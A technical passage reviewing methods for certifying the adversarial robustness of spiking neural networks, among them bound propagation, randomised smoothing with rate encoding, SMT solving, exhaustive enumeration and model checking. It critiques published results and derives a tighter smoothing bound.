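Such a sweep is practical for small networks. Five thresholds, three windows and three leak factors make 45 combinations, or 225 networks if each combination is trained from five sets of starting weights. At the ASSG speed given earlier, running 1,000 iterations on 1,000 pictures for every network would take about 38 hours on one data-centre GPU. Training, the other attacks and the longer windows would add to that time. The tester should choose the best setting on one set of pictures, then retrain with that setting from new starting weights and report robust accuracy on pictures not used to choose it.

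## Mathematical certificates of robustness

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate guarantees that no permitted change to a given input alters the network's answer. Researchers have tried two ways to obtain certificates for SNNs. Bound propagation calculates lower and upper limits on each neuron's potential. Randomised smoothing runs the network many times on noisy copies of the input and relies on the average answer changing only gradually as the input changes.

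### Passing intervals through a spiking neuron

Bound propagation starts with an interval for every input value and works out, layer by layer, which values each unit can take. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted two such methods from conventional networks to SNNs. The simpler one, S-IBP (IBP stands for interval bound propagation), stores a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's potential at each time step.

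A spike that is certain to arrive adds its weight to both ends of the interval bounding the neuron's potential. A spike that may or may not arrive raises the upper end if its weight is positive and lowers the lower end if its weight is negative. After these updates, if the whole interval lies below the threshold, the neuron does not spike, and the interval carries over to the next step, reduced by leakage. If the whole interval lies at or above the threshold, the neuron spikes and resets to zero. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the neuron may or may not spike, and its potential afterward lies between zero (or the lower end, if that is negative) and the threshold.

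Suppose the neuron from the first table, with leak factor 0.5 and threshold 1, receives an input between 0.64 and 0.72 at every step.

| Step | Lowest potential | Highest potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | no |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.08 | may or may not |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.22 | may or may not |

The interval is 0.08 wide at step 1, 0.12 at step 2 and 0.58 at step 3. The neuron always spikes exactly once, but these bounds also allow it to spike twice or not at all. If it spikes at step 2, its potential restarts from zero and reaches at most 0.72 at step 3. If it does not, it carries over a potential of at least 0.48 and reaches at least 1.12. S-IBP cannot rule out the other spike counts because it stores the spike and the remaining potential as separate intervals, without recording how they depend on each other.

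*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that interval bounds often become useless in deep conventional networks because intervals discard the relation between a unit's input and its output. In an SNN, the intervals also widen from one time step to the next. Because a spike is all or nothing, a neuron whose range of possible potentials even barely crosses the threshold adds the full weight of its connection to the uncertainty in the next neuron's input.

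The second method, S-CROWN, starts from the S-IBP intervals and bounds each operation by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. It then works backwards from the output to the input. If s is the spike (0 or 1), l the lowest potential and z the potential left after the reset, the bounds for an uncertain neuron are

(1 − s) · l ≤ z ≤ (1 − s) · θ

This keeps the link that S-IBP loses, since a spike forces z to zero. For the neuron in the table, the S-CROWN rules give an upper limit of 1.81 spikes in three steps, which means at most one. But the lower limit is −0.5, which is looser than the obvious limit of zero, because a straight line fits a jump poorly.

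### What the 37.7-point result measures

Liang and colleagues trained networks using the S-CROWN lower bound on the output as the loss, so the networks learned to keep the correct class ahead even in the worst case the bounds allowed. They tested a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and N-MNIST, with ten time steps. They raised the budget gradually over 250 rounds of training, then kept it at full size for another 50.

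They then attacked 300 test inputs per dataset, using networks with and without this training. The table gives the largest attack budget for each network. For images, the budget is the width of the interval around each pixel value, so a training budget of 0.12 lets a pixel move by 0.06 either way. For N-MNIST, the budget is a share of the entries.

| Dataset and network | Training budget | Attack budget | Clean error, ordinary → robust training | Error under attack, ordinary → robust training |
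|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.12 | 0.190 | 0.3% → 4.0% | 50.7% → 13.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.12 | 0.154 | 0.3% → 5.0% | 50.0% → 24.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.005 | 0.100 | 10.3% → 16.7% | 52.3% → 34.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.01 | 0.114 | 13.3% → 13.6% | 49.7% → 38.7% |
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 1.3% → 4.3% | 49.0% → 12.0% |
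| N-MNIST, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.0014 | 3.7% → 3.7% | 48.7% → 18.3% |

The paper's main result, in the top row, is a 37.7-percentage-point drop in attack error with a 3.7-point loss of clean accuracy. All the errors in the table were measured by running the network or attacking it, and none is certified. The 13.0 per cent means that a gradient attack succeeded on 39 of 300 pictures. For both picture datasets, the attack budgets in the table are larger than the training budgets, so the bounds used in training did not cover the attacks.

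In Liang and colleagues' own figures, robust training raised the convolutional network's error under attack from 19.7 to 22.0 per cent on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.04. This contradicts their statement that robust training made the networks harder to attack in every case.

The paper also plots an error rate based on the S-CROWN bounds as training proceeds. This rate is closer to a certificate, but it does not certify the finished network. The team trained with three time steps, although the networks normally use ten, because the bounds seemed to become too loose over longer windows. Longer windows also made robust training slower. With three steps, each round took 7.7 times as long as a round of ordinary training, and with five steps it took 12.9 times as long.

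The team acknowledges a further difficulty with bounding the inputs. At each step of an N-MNIST recording, the method randomly marks about 12 of the 2,312 entries as uncertain. The bounds cover changes to those entries only, but an attacker can change others. Intervals wide enough to cover every possible choice would make every entry uncertain. For pictures, the difficulty comes from rate encoding, because random sampling can turn a picture of mid-tones into any pattern of spikes.

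In training, Liang and colleagues dealt with the randomness by encoding the darkest and the brightest permitted picture with the same random numbers, so the bounds hold only for that draw. A device with a fixed sequence of random numbers could therefore have a valid certificate, even against an attacker who knows the sequence, and so could a network with direct encoding, which involves no sampling. In both cases the bounds would have to cover all the time steps and be narrow enough to separate the classes. If they are too wide, only an exact method, such as the solver-based one in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (2024), can determine whether the network is robust.

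### Rate encoding as a source of certificates

Randomised smoothing uses random noise, which is an obstacle for bound propagation. It turns any classifier into a smoothed one, which outputs the class that the original classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. A small change to the input hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it hardly changes how often the original classifier gives each class.

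In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) observed that a rate-encoded SNN already contains the noise needed to certify its robustness. Its first layer receives random spikes, so each run on the same image gives a noisy vote on the image's class. They used this to derive what they describe as the first certified robustness result for SNNs.

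The proof bounds how fast the vote can change as the picture changes. Suppose that changing the picture by an l1 distance d changes the probability of any class by at most L · d. If the leading class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the gap between them shrinks by at most 2L · d, so the leader stays ahead as long as d is smaller than (p₁ − p₂) / (2L).

With a single time step, L is 1. To see why, fix every pixel but one and let x be that pixel's brightness. The probability of a class is then

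x · A + (1 − x) · B

where A is the class's probability if the pixel spikes and B its probability if it does not. The slope is A − B, which always lies between −1 and 1. With T time steps, the expression becomes a polynomial in x, and Mukhoty and colleagues show that its slope is at most T · 3^(T−1). Because the other classes together have probability 1 − p, where p is now the leader's probability, they arrive at the guarantee

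‖δ‖₁ < (p − 0.5) / (T · 3^(T−1))

Here ‖δ‖₁ is the total change over all pixel values. If p = 0.9 and T = 1, the vote is safe against a total change of up to 0.4, or 102 grey levels. The limit falls to 0.0037 when T = 4, less than one grey level in one pixel, and to 0.00002 when T = 8.

#### The certification procedure

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it from repeated runs. It encodes the picture 10 times with fresh random numbers and picks the most frequent class. It then encodes the picture another 100 times and counts how often that class recurs. Counting on separate runs avoids a bias towards a class that appeared unusually often in the first 10 by chance.

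The procedure uses the count to calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99 per cent confidence. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, according to *RRISE* (2026), a study of smoothing in conventional networks. If 97 of 100 runs agree, the limit is about 0.90, and if all 100 agree, it is 0.955. When the limit is at least 0.5, the procedure returns the class and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

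Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct class and a radius at least that large. The radius is the total change in grey levels. The table gives the results for networks with T = 4 and no adversarial training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Lower limit for p | Radius in grey levels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | SVHN |
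|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 72.48% | 41.80% | 51.38% | 81.67% |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 67.62% | 37.62% | 46.70% | 76.85% |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 60.29% | 32.02% | 41.04% | 69.15% |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 49.71% | 25.36% | 33.54% | 56.67% |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 37.01% | 18.49% | 24.52% | 41.18% |

An ordinary digital picture cannot change by less than one grey level, so the guarantees in the first four rows cover no possible change to such a picture. The guarantee in the last row covers a change of one level in one colour value. With 100 runs, a limit of 0.95 requires all 100 to agree, so the 37.01 per cent is the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly in all 100 runs. Adversarial training raised this share only to 38.78 per cent.

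These figures are certified statistically. Each certificate has up to a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so in a test set of 10,000 certified pictures, around 100 certificates could be false.

#### The size of the guarantee

The standard attack on CIFAR-10 changes all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255, which gives an l1 norm of about 96. The largest radius the theorem can certify is 0.5, with T = 1 and perfect agreement, so the attack is almost 200 times too large to be covered. With T = 4, it is about 21,000 times too large.

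Mukhoty and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation for the robustness of rate-encoded networks in experiments. In their tests, seven-step PGD at 8/255 left a rate-encoded CIFAR-10 network with 37.4 per cent accuracy and a directly encoded one with 0.1 per cent. The theorem cannot account for this difference, because its guarantee covers only perturbations much smaller than the attack's. Smoothing may still contribute, but so may the noisy gradients that make rate-encoded networks hard to attack.

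The paper also compares the certificates with an l1 version of PGD for total changes of up to four grey levels. Certified accuracy must fall to zero at about 1.2 levels, and the paper describes the gap between the certified and PGD curves as room for improvement in theory or experiment.

### A tighter bound for rate encoding

Much of the gap comes from the factor T · 3^(T−1), which is larger than necessary because the proof drops the negative terms in the polynomial's slope. A simple argument reduces the factor to T. This argument does not come from a published paper, and neither the 2024 paper nor the group's 2025 follow-up on signed rate encoding contains it.

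Suppose the encoder uses the same random numbers for the original and altered pictures, as Liang and colleagues did for their darkest and brightest pictures. Each picture still gets spikes with the right probabilities, and each spike for value i differs between the two with probability |δᵢ|, as in the earlier count of flipped spikes.

The probability that at least one spike differs, over all values and all T steps, is therefore at most

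T · Σ |δᵢ| = T · ‖δ‖₁

If no spike differs, the network receives identical inputs and gives identical answers. The probability of the leading class can thus fall by at most T · ‖δ‖₁, and it stays above one half whenever

‖δ‖₁ < (p − 0.5) / T

For p = 0.9 and T = 4, this gives 0.1, or 25 grey levels, instead of 0.0037. Every radius in the table grows 27-fold without any new runs, so the network with 37.01 per cent certified accuracy at 1.06 grey levels has the same certified accuracy at 28.7 grey levels.

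No factor smaller than T holds for every network. For example, a network could answer "a" whenever a certain black pixel has spiked at least once. If an attacker raises that pixel's brightness from 0 to a small value d, the probability of "a" rises from 0 to about T · d. The argument also works for signed rate encoding, because a change of |δᵢ| alters a spike with probability at most |δᵢ|, even if the value changes sign.

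With this improvement, the certificate covers small local changes, such as a 25-level error in one colour value. It still does not cover a single value flipping from black to white, a change of 255 levels. An attack of 8/255 on the whole picture adds up to 24,576 levels, nearly a thousand times the radius.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that, for Gaussian noise, a radius based on the two leading classes can certify pictures for which no class wins half of the votes. The same holds here. If the leading class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.15, the radius with T = 4 is 0.30 / 8 = 0.0375, or about 9.6 grey levels, whereas the 2024 procedure abstains. This could matter most for CIFAR-100, where votes can split among a hundred classes.

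Both versions of the bound assume that the attacker chooses the picture before the encoder draws its random numbers. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can predict those numbers, or one who flips spikes after encoding, as in Mukhoty and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

### The guarantee covers a vote, and votes cost energy

The certificate covers the class the network would choose most often over unlimited runs on the same picture, not the result of a single run. With p = 0.9, one run in ten gives a different answer even without an attack. At the edge of the certified radius, the probability of the correct class may have fallen to just over one half, so a device that runs the network once could be wrong almost half the time without violating the certificate.

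A real device can run the network only a limited number of times, so its majority vote is reliable only for attacks some way inside the radius. If p = 0.9 and the attack is half as large as the tightened radius, each run still gives the right answer at least 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 21 runs is then correct with a probability of about 97 per cent. Mukhoty and colleagues also describe a more cautious vote, in which the device abstains unless the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. At 99 per cent confidence, the usual two-sided test needs at least eight runs, even if they all agree.

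Voting over repeated runs makes the network's answers steadier and improves its accuracy on clean images. In the 2024 experiments, using ten runs instead of one raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.55 to 83.22 per cent, with little further gain beyond 20 runs. Accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 37.37 to 37.74 per cent. In the 2025 experiments, the attacker also averaged over ten runs, which gave it a steadier gradient. Clean accuracy rose from 78.79 to 84.10 per cent, but accuracy under PGD fell from 38.87 to 33.27 per cent.

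On a low-power device, running the network repeatedly may remove the reason for using an SNN. Ten runs take about ten times the energy, and ten times as long unless the chip has room for several copies of the network. The sixfold energy saving that Courtois and colleagues cite for neuromorphic chips would be gone after six runs. If each run took as much time and energy as the SpikingNav image encoder used per picture on its chip, ten runs would take 34 seconds and 39 joules.

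For a fixed total number of time steps, the tightened bound generally gives a larger radius for many short runs than for one long run. Forty steps allow ten runs with T = 4, which give a radius of (p − 0.5) / 4, or one run with T = 40, which gives (p − 0.5) / 40. Longer runs usually agree more often, which raises p, but p − 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so the radius at T = 40 is at most 0.0125.

Certification needs 110 runs per picture. A developer can do these on an ordinary computer before deployment, but the certificates then apply only to the test pictures. A new picture from the device's camera has no certificate unless the device carries out the procedure itself. For conventional networks with Gaussian noise, *RRISE* proposes avoiding these repeated runs by training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. It then calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii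 hold with high probability. A rate-encoded SNN would need such a predictor trained and calibrated for spike noise.

### Gaussian noise instead of random spikes

With rate encoding, each pixel's brightness determines its noise, and a black pixel has none, so a developer cannot choose the amount. *RSC-SNN* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds Gaussian noise to the picture, clips the result to the permitted range and feeds it to the network by direct encoding. In the main version, the noise is the same at every time step.

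They argue that this is conceptually equivalent to rate encoding because both give the correct brightness on average and produce similar-looking inputs. This similarity explains the idea but does not prove robustness. All of their robustness results come from testing against attacks. The table shows results for a small CIFAR-10 network under seven-step PGD at 8/255 and under a version of PGD that averages its gradient over the noise. The number after RSC, the method's name, is the noise level.

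| Encoding | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.69% | 0.03% | not reported |
| Rate | 83.18% | 22.16% | not reported |
| RSC, 0.1 | 80.29% | 37.28% | 28.72% |
| RSC, 0.5 | 78.67% | 58.94% | 48.93% |

Averaging the gradient lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points, so part of the apparent robustness came from noise in the attack. On ImageNet, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 7.38 per cent at the lower noise level. Wu and colleagues found no sign of misleading gradients in several checks, but they did not try the stronger surrogates described earlier.

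They could have calculated certificates. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the standard result is that the vote withstands every change whose l2 size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks, traces this to the same principle as the spike certificate, a limit on how fast the smoothed output can change. The limit depends only on the noise level, so the theorem applies to an SNN as much as to any other classifier.

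If the label 0.1 is the variance of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ is 0.316, and p = 0.9 gives an l2 radius of 0.41. This radius covers changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 1.9 grey levels. With the same p and T = 4, the tightened spike certificate covers a total change of only 25 levels across the whole picture. However, for the l2 radius to cover the customary change of 8/255 in every value, all but about two in 100 million runs would have to agree, and confirming that would take hundreds of millions of runs per picture. More noise would reduce the number of runs needed, provided the network could still recognise the pictures.

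## Proof by solver and by exhaustive search

Exact methods avoid the loose bounds of bound propagation. Given enough time, they either prove that no permitted change to an input alters the network's answer or find a change that does. Researchers have tried two such methods on SNNs. One translates the network into a logical formula for a solver, and the other runs the network on every permitted variation of the input.

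### Turning a network into a formula

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) takes a formula about numbers and looks for values that make it true. To check robustness on an input, the developer gives it the formula

network ∧ budget ∧ ¬(same answer)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The network part holds the neuron equations, so any values that satisfy it describe a possible run of the network. The budget part restricts the input to permitted changes of the original, and the last part requires a different answer.

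If the solver finds such values, it returns SAT (satisfiable). The values include an altered input, a counterexample that the developer can confirm by running the network on it. If the solver proves that no such values exist, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the network is robust on the original input within the perturbation budget. If the solver runs out of time, it has not shown whether the network is robust on that input.

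In *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) encoded SNNs this way for Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. They tried the method on handwritten digits and on IRIS, a small set of flower measurements. They assumed an attacker who can flip a limited number of spikes in a rate-encoded input. As with bound propagation, a proof holds only for one random encoding of the picture.

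In 2024, Seong, Kim and Ko switched to time-to-first-spike encoding in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*. Each pixel has exactly one spike, so the attacker can only move spikes in time. The neurons have no leak. If sᵢ is the step at which neuron i spikes and wᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron j in the next layer, the potential of neuron j at step t is the total weight of the neurons that have spiked by then:

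pⱼ(t) = Σ wᵢⱼ · 1(sᵢ ≤ t)

Here 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Further constraints make neuron j spike one step after its potential first reaches the threshold, or at the last step if it never does. The budget allows a total shift of at most Δ steps, measured in the same way as for the retiming attacks.

The network chooses the class whose output neuron spikes first. The answer y therefore stays the same if

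sₙ > s_y for every other output neuron n

and the solver looks for an input that violates this.

Suppose input A spikes at step 1 and input B at step 3, in a window of eight steps numbered from 0. Output neuron X receives a weight of 1.2 from A and nothing from B, while output neuron Y receives 0.3 from A and 0.8 from B. With a threshold of 1, X spikes at step 2 and Y at step 4, so the network's answer is X. With Δ = 1, the attacker can delay A by one step or bring B forward by one. Either way, X still spikes one step before Y, so the formula is UNSAT. With Δ = 2, the attacker can do both, which makes X and Y spike at step 3. The formula is SAT because a tie violates the condition.

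### What the solver could prove

Seong and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, a window of five time steps and a total shift of one. The attacker can therefore move one pixel's spike by one step, or about a fifth of the brightness range. They checked 14 pictures for each network. The table gives the results, with mean times for the robust pictures. The last column is for direct enumeration, which runs the network on every permitted input.

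| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Robust | Not robust | Solver | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 11 | 3 | 2,660 s | 0.161 s |
| MNIST | 20 | 12 | 2 | 17,000 s | 0.168 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3 | 11 | 3,074 s | 0.184 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 5 | 9 | 14,000 s | 0.172 s |

The solver and enumeration found the same number of robust images in every case. With 20 hidden neurons on MNIST, the solver took almost five hours per robust image, and enumeration was about 100,000 times faster.

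The solver did even worse on rate-encoded networks of the same size, with a budget of one flipped spike. On MNIST with 10 hidden neurons, it found a counterexample for all 14 pictures in about an hour each. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached a result for only one of 14 pictures within 150,000 seconds, or nearly 42 hours. It never proved a rate-encoded input robust in these tests.

The proofs are exact, but the networks are too inaccurate for practical use. The MNIST networks with time-to-first-spike encoding were 59 per cent accurate with 10 hidden neurons and 79 per cent with 20. The formula compares the altered answer with the network's original answer, not with the correct label, so a network can be provably robust on a picture that it misclassifies. Fourteen pictures are also weak evidence about a whole dataset. If they were a random sample, 11 robust pictures would be compatible with a true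 share between about 49 and 95 per cent.

### Running every permitted input

A digit image has 784 pixels, and each pixel's spike can move one step earlier or later, so a total shift of one allows at most 1,568 altered inputs. Seong and colleagues use the term direct counterexample search for running the network on each of these inputs and stopping if the answer changes. If none of them changes the answer, the search proves robustness as firmly as an UNSAT result would.

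The solver is slower because it treats the potentials and spike times of all the neurons as unknowns, although the input determines them. More neurons and time steps add unknowns, and the solver's time grew roughly exponentially as the window lengthened from five to eight steps. Enumeration just calculates these values, so a larger network only slows each run. The next table gives mean times for robust MNIST images on larger networks.

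| Hidden neurons | Time steps | Robust at shift 1 | Time at shift 1 | Time at shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 11 of 14 | 2.0 s | 635 s |
| 512 | 128 | 13 of 14 | 3.2 s | 891 s |
| 512 | 192 | 14 of 14 | 4.0 s | 1,138 s |
| 512 | 256 | 14 of 14 | 5.1 s | 1,752 s |
| 128 | 256 | 11 of 14 | 1.4 s | 607 s |

Quadrupling either the number of time steps or the number of hidden neurons roughly tripled the time at shift 2. Adding a hidden layer should have a similarly modest effect, though Seong and colleagues tested only networks with one. A second layer of 512 neurons would add about 262,000 weights to the existing 407,000, so each run might take 1.6 times as long, while the number of runs would stay the same.

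The networks with more time steps look more robust in the table, but they were also tested against smaller changes in brightness. Shifting a spike by one step changes brightness by about four grey levels in a network with 64 steps and by one grey level in a network with 256. Testing the 256-step network against the same change in brightness would require raising the total shift from one to four, which makes enumeration impractical.

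Enumeration would also work for flipped spikes. A rate-encoded digit with five time steps has 3,920 entries, so flipping one entry gives 3,920 possible altered inputs. At the speed measured on the network with 10 hidden neurons, checking them all would take about 0.4 seconds. Seong and colleagues report enumeration results only for shifted spikes, so their comparison of the two encodings partly reflects the solver's inefficiency.

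Time-to-first-spike encoding has a clearer advantage with longer windows, because the number of small shifts does not depend on the window's length. With 64 steps, two flips allow about 1.26 billion altered inputs, while a total shift of two allows 1.23 million.

### The cost of a larger budget

A total shift of two can come from one spike moving two steps, which gives at most 1,568 inputs. It can also come from two spikes moving one step each. With 306,936 pairs of pixels and four combinations of directions, this gives another 1,227,744 inputs. The same method gives the other counts in this table. The times are for 512 hidden neurons and 64 steps. The times for shifts of three and four assume the speed measured at a shift of two.

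| Total shift | Altered inputs, at most | Time per robust picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,568 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 1,229,312 | 10.6 minutes |
| 3 | 642,520,928 | about 4 days |
| 4 | about 252 billion | about 4 years |

The true counts are lower because a spike at the first or last step can move in only one direction. If four-fifths of the pixels are black, for example, checking a shift of three takes a little over two days instead of four. But each extra step still multiplies the work by several hundred, so a computer a thousand times faster could extend the search by little more than one step.

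The published algorithm lists only shifts that add up to exactly Δ. A guarantee for every total up to two therefore requires separate runs for Δ = 1 and Δ = 2, but the extra run takes only seconds.

These budgets are tiny compared with those in attack experiments. If every pixel's spike could move by one step in either direction, there would be up to 3⁷⁸⁴ inputs, or about 10³⁷⁴. In principle, a solver has an advantage over exhaustive search because it can rule out many inputs with a single argument, but the results above give little hope of that on larger networks.

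Coarse time steps reduce the number of distinct inputs to check for some pixel budgets. The network receives only spike times, so images with the same spike times are the same input. With five equal steps, each step covers about 51 grey levels, and a change of up to 8/255 can alter the spike time only of pixels within eight levels of one of the four boundaries between steps. Each of those pixels has two possible spike times, and all the others have one.

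Suppose a digit has 100 mid-tone pixels spread evenly over the brightness range, and the rest are black or white. About 25 of the mid-tone pixels are close enough to a boundary to change their spike time, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, inputs. At the speed measured on the network with 10 hidden neurons, an exact check would take about an hour. Seong and colleagues did not test budgets of this kind. The method would not reach the usual digit budget of 0.3, because every pixel could change its spike time. It would also fail on photographs, which have far more mid-tones.

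A developer can also use counterexamples for training. Seong and colleagues trained a network on altered versions of a picture, with its original answer as the label, and the network became robust on some pictures where it had not been before. They give no figures for the effect on other pictures. In a real application, shifts of single pixels may not be the most useful timing changes to enumerate. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) examines timing weaknesses in sound.

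### Sigma-delta networks

Sigma-delta networks are relatives of SNNs that process a sequence of frames, such as a video. Their neurons transmit the change since the previous frame instead of the full value, so they send little when the picture stays the same. The transmitted changes are rounded numbers rather than identical spikes, and results for these networks do not carry over directly to leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

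*Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (Das, 2025) uses the Z3 solver to check the adversarial robustness of sigma delta networks. It limits the number of frames the attacker may change, the number of values changed in each of those frames, and the size of each change. The tests used sequences of 4, 8, 16 or 32 handwritten digits, and the network chose a class by majority vote over the frames. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was between 92 and 95 per cent. The dissertation does not give the number of neurons.

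In one test, the attacker could remove whole frames. Das checked ten sequences for each setting, with a limit of one hour per sequence. With four frames, removing one could change the answer on six sequences. With 16 frames, removing any five left the answer unchanged on all ten sequences, but removing six could change it on four of them. With 32 frames and up to ten removals, the solver found counterexamples for two sequences and ran out of time on the other eight.

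Das concludes that longer sequences make the network more robust, because the solver found fewer counterexamples for them. The results for up to 16 frames partly support this, but at 32 frames the number of counterexamples fell mainly because the solver did not finish. Some of the perfect scores for short sequences are also not evidence of robustness, because the budget is a percentage of the frames, rounded to a whole number, and 10 per cent of four frames rounds to zero. In the most detailed test, all 16 settings with this budget took about 221 seconds, whatever the limits on values and sizes, as expected if the budget permits no change.

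Exhaustive search could have replaced the solver in part of this work. The dissertation describes a removed frame as one with all its values set to zero. If the attacker can only remove frames, there are just 8,008 ways to remove six out of 16, and a program could try them all. Changes of variable size to individual pixels have far too many combinations to try. In the tests of those changes, the solver timed out on every sequence of 16 or 32 frames.

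#### A bound that could produce false proofs

To speed up the solver, Das added limits on the value that each neuron accumulates. If every input to a neuron lies between α and β, the dissertation puts the accumulated value between

Σ w · α and Σ w · β

plus a bias term that is the same on both sides. This is correct only if no weight is negative. For a single weight of −1 and an input between 0 and 1, the rule requires a value that is at least 0 and at most −1. No number satisfies this, so the whole formula becomes UNSAT and the solver reports the network as robust, even if it is not.

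The published results show no sign of such an error. The version with the added limits never found fewer counterexamples than the version without them, so the program may handle negative weights correctly even though the written rule does not. A developer can test for this kind of error by removing the last part of the formula, which requires a different answer. The rest must be SAT because the unaltered input satisfies it, so an UNSAT result means the encoding is wrong. The developer can also run the network on random permitted inputs and check that the calculated values satisfy every constraint. This would expose limits that are too narrow but not contradictory.

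Das also encoded a sigma-delta version of PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, and proposed simplifying it before verification. The dissertation contains no verification results for the network.

### Output limits for spiking controllers

Most other formal proofs about SNNs concern properties other than adversarial robustness. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) checked whether a spiking controller's output always stays within a safe range. They converted five conventional controllers into SNNs whose neurons can emit spikes of different whole-number sizes. The smallest has one hidden layer of 10 neurons and balances a pendulum. The other four have up to five hidden layers and control a single pendulum, a double pendulum or the speed of a car.

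Researchers expressed each controller as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They then used the solver Gurobi to look for an input that drives the output out of range. If none exists, the controller keeps its output in range for every starting condition in a given set, such as all pendulum positions between −0.5 and 0.5.

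The method proved two of the five controllers safe in this sense. The smallest controller needed a window of 10 steps, and its checks took 0.07 seconds in total. The double-pendulum controller needed a window of six steps, and its checks took 3.7 seconds. The other three left the safe range at every window length that met the accuracy target. For these, 500 random simulations were enough to find a violation, so Gupta and colleagues did not need the solver to reject them.

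Average accuracy was a poor guide to safety. In a double-pendulum example, a controller with three time steps met the target mean squared error of 0.4 against the conventional controller, but its output could still leave the safe range. Adding a fourth step prevented this. The single-pendulum controller failed the safety check at every window from four to 20 steps, although its error had fallen to 0.0014 by step 17.

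The safe range is a simplification. Gupta and colleagues assumed that the conventional controller is safe and took the range from its outputs after one control cycle. Checking one cycle against this range does not establish whether the pendulum will stay up or fall. They left the repeated interaction between controller and pendulum for later work.

The same program could check adversarial robustness. The developer would limit the inputs to a small range around one set of sensor readings, instead of covering all starting conditions, and check whether the output can change by more than a chosen tolerance. The controllers have only two to five inputs, so this range is much easier to handle than one for an image with hundreds of pixels.

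### Model checking of random neurons

Some SNN models include neurons whose probability of spiking depends on their potential. A probabilistic model checker turns such a network into a set of states with a probability for each transition between them, and calculates how likely the network is to behave in a given way. The usual tool is PRISM.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) applies the model checker PRISM to circuits of one to three neurons. In one circuit, two neurons inhibit each other. PRISM took 0.37 seconds to verify that, with probability 1, the second neuron eventually stops spiking permanently while the first continues. Other checks confirmed that a neuron pauses after each spike and that a third neuron responds to the right combination of inputs. These properties matter for models of the brain,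 but none of them involves an attacker who changes the input.

The number of states limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, counted 18 reachable states for one neuron in their most detailed model and 362,289 for a chain of four. A five-neuron network exceeded the 2-gigabyte memory limit. When they rounded all weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3, the five-neuron network had 98 states. They estimate that, with rounded weights, the detailed model can handle up to about eight neurons and a simpler version more than ten.

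However, rounding can change whether a neuron spikes. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 120 and two inputs of weight 50 cannot spike, even when both inputs spike together. After rounding, both weights become 2 and the threshold becomes 4, so the neuron can spike. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements occur only when the total input is close to the threshold. An attacker would also look for harmful changes there, so a proof about the rounded network would be weak evidence that the original is robust.

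In principle, a model checker could calculate the exact probability that a rate-encoded network chooses a class, which randomised smoothing can only estimate from repeated runs. But model checkers can handle only around ten neurons, far too few for image recognition.

### Whether general verifiers accept SNNs

Ready-made verification tools exist for conventional networks, but current ones do not support spiking neurons directly. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that handles many kinds of network, including video and graph networks. Its list of activation functions includes ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), sigmoid, tanh and similar continuous functions, but no spike function. NNV3 uses the abbreviation SSNN for semantic segmentation networks, which label each pixel of a picture, not for spiking networks. Luna, which LeCates and Wu (2026) describe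 in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, supports only ReLU and sigmoid activations.

A translation is possible for some SNNs. If all the weights, thresholds and inputs are whole numbers and the neurons have no leak, every potential V is a whole number too, and the spike is exactly

S = ReLU(V − θ + 1) − ReLU(V − θ)

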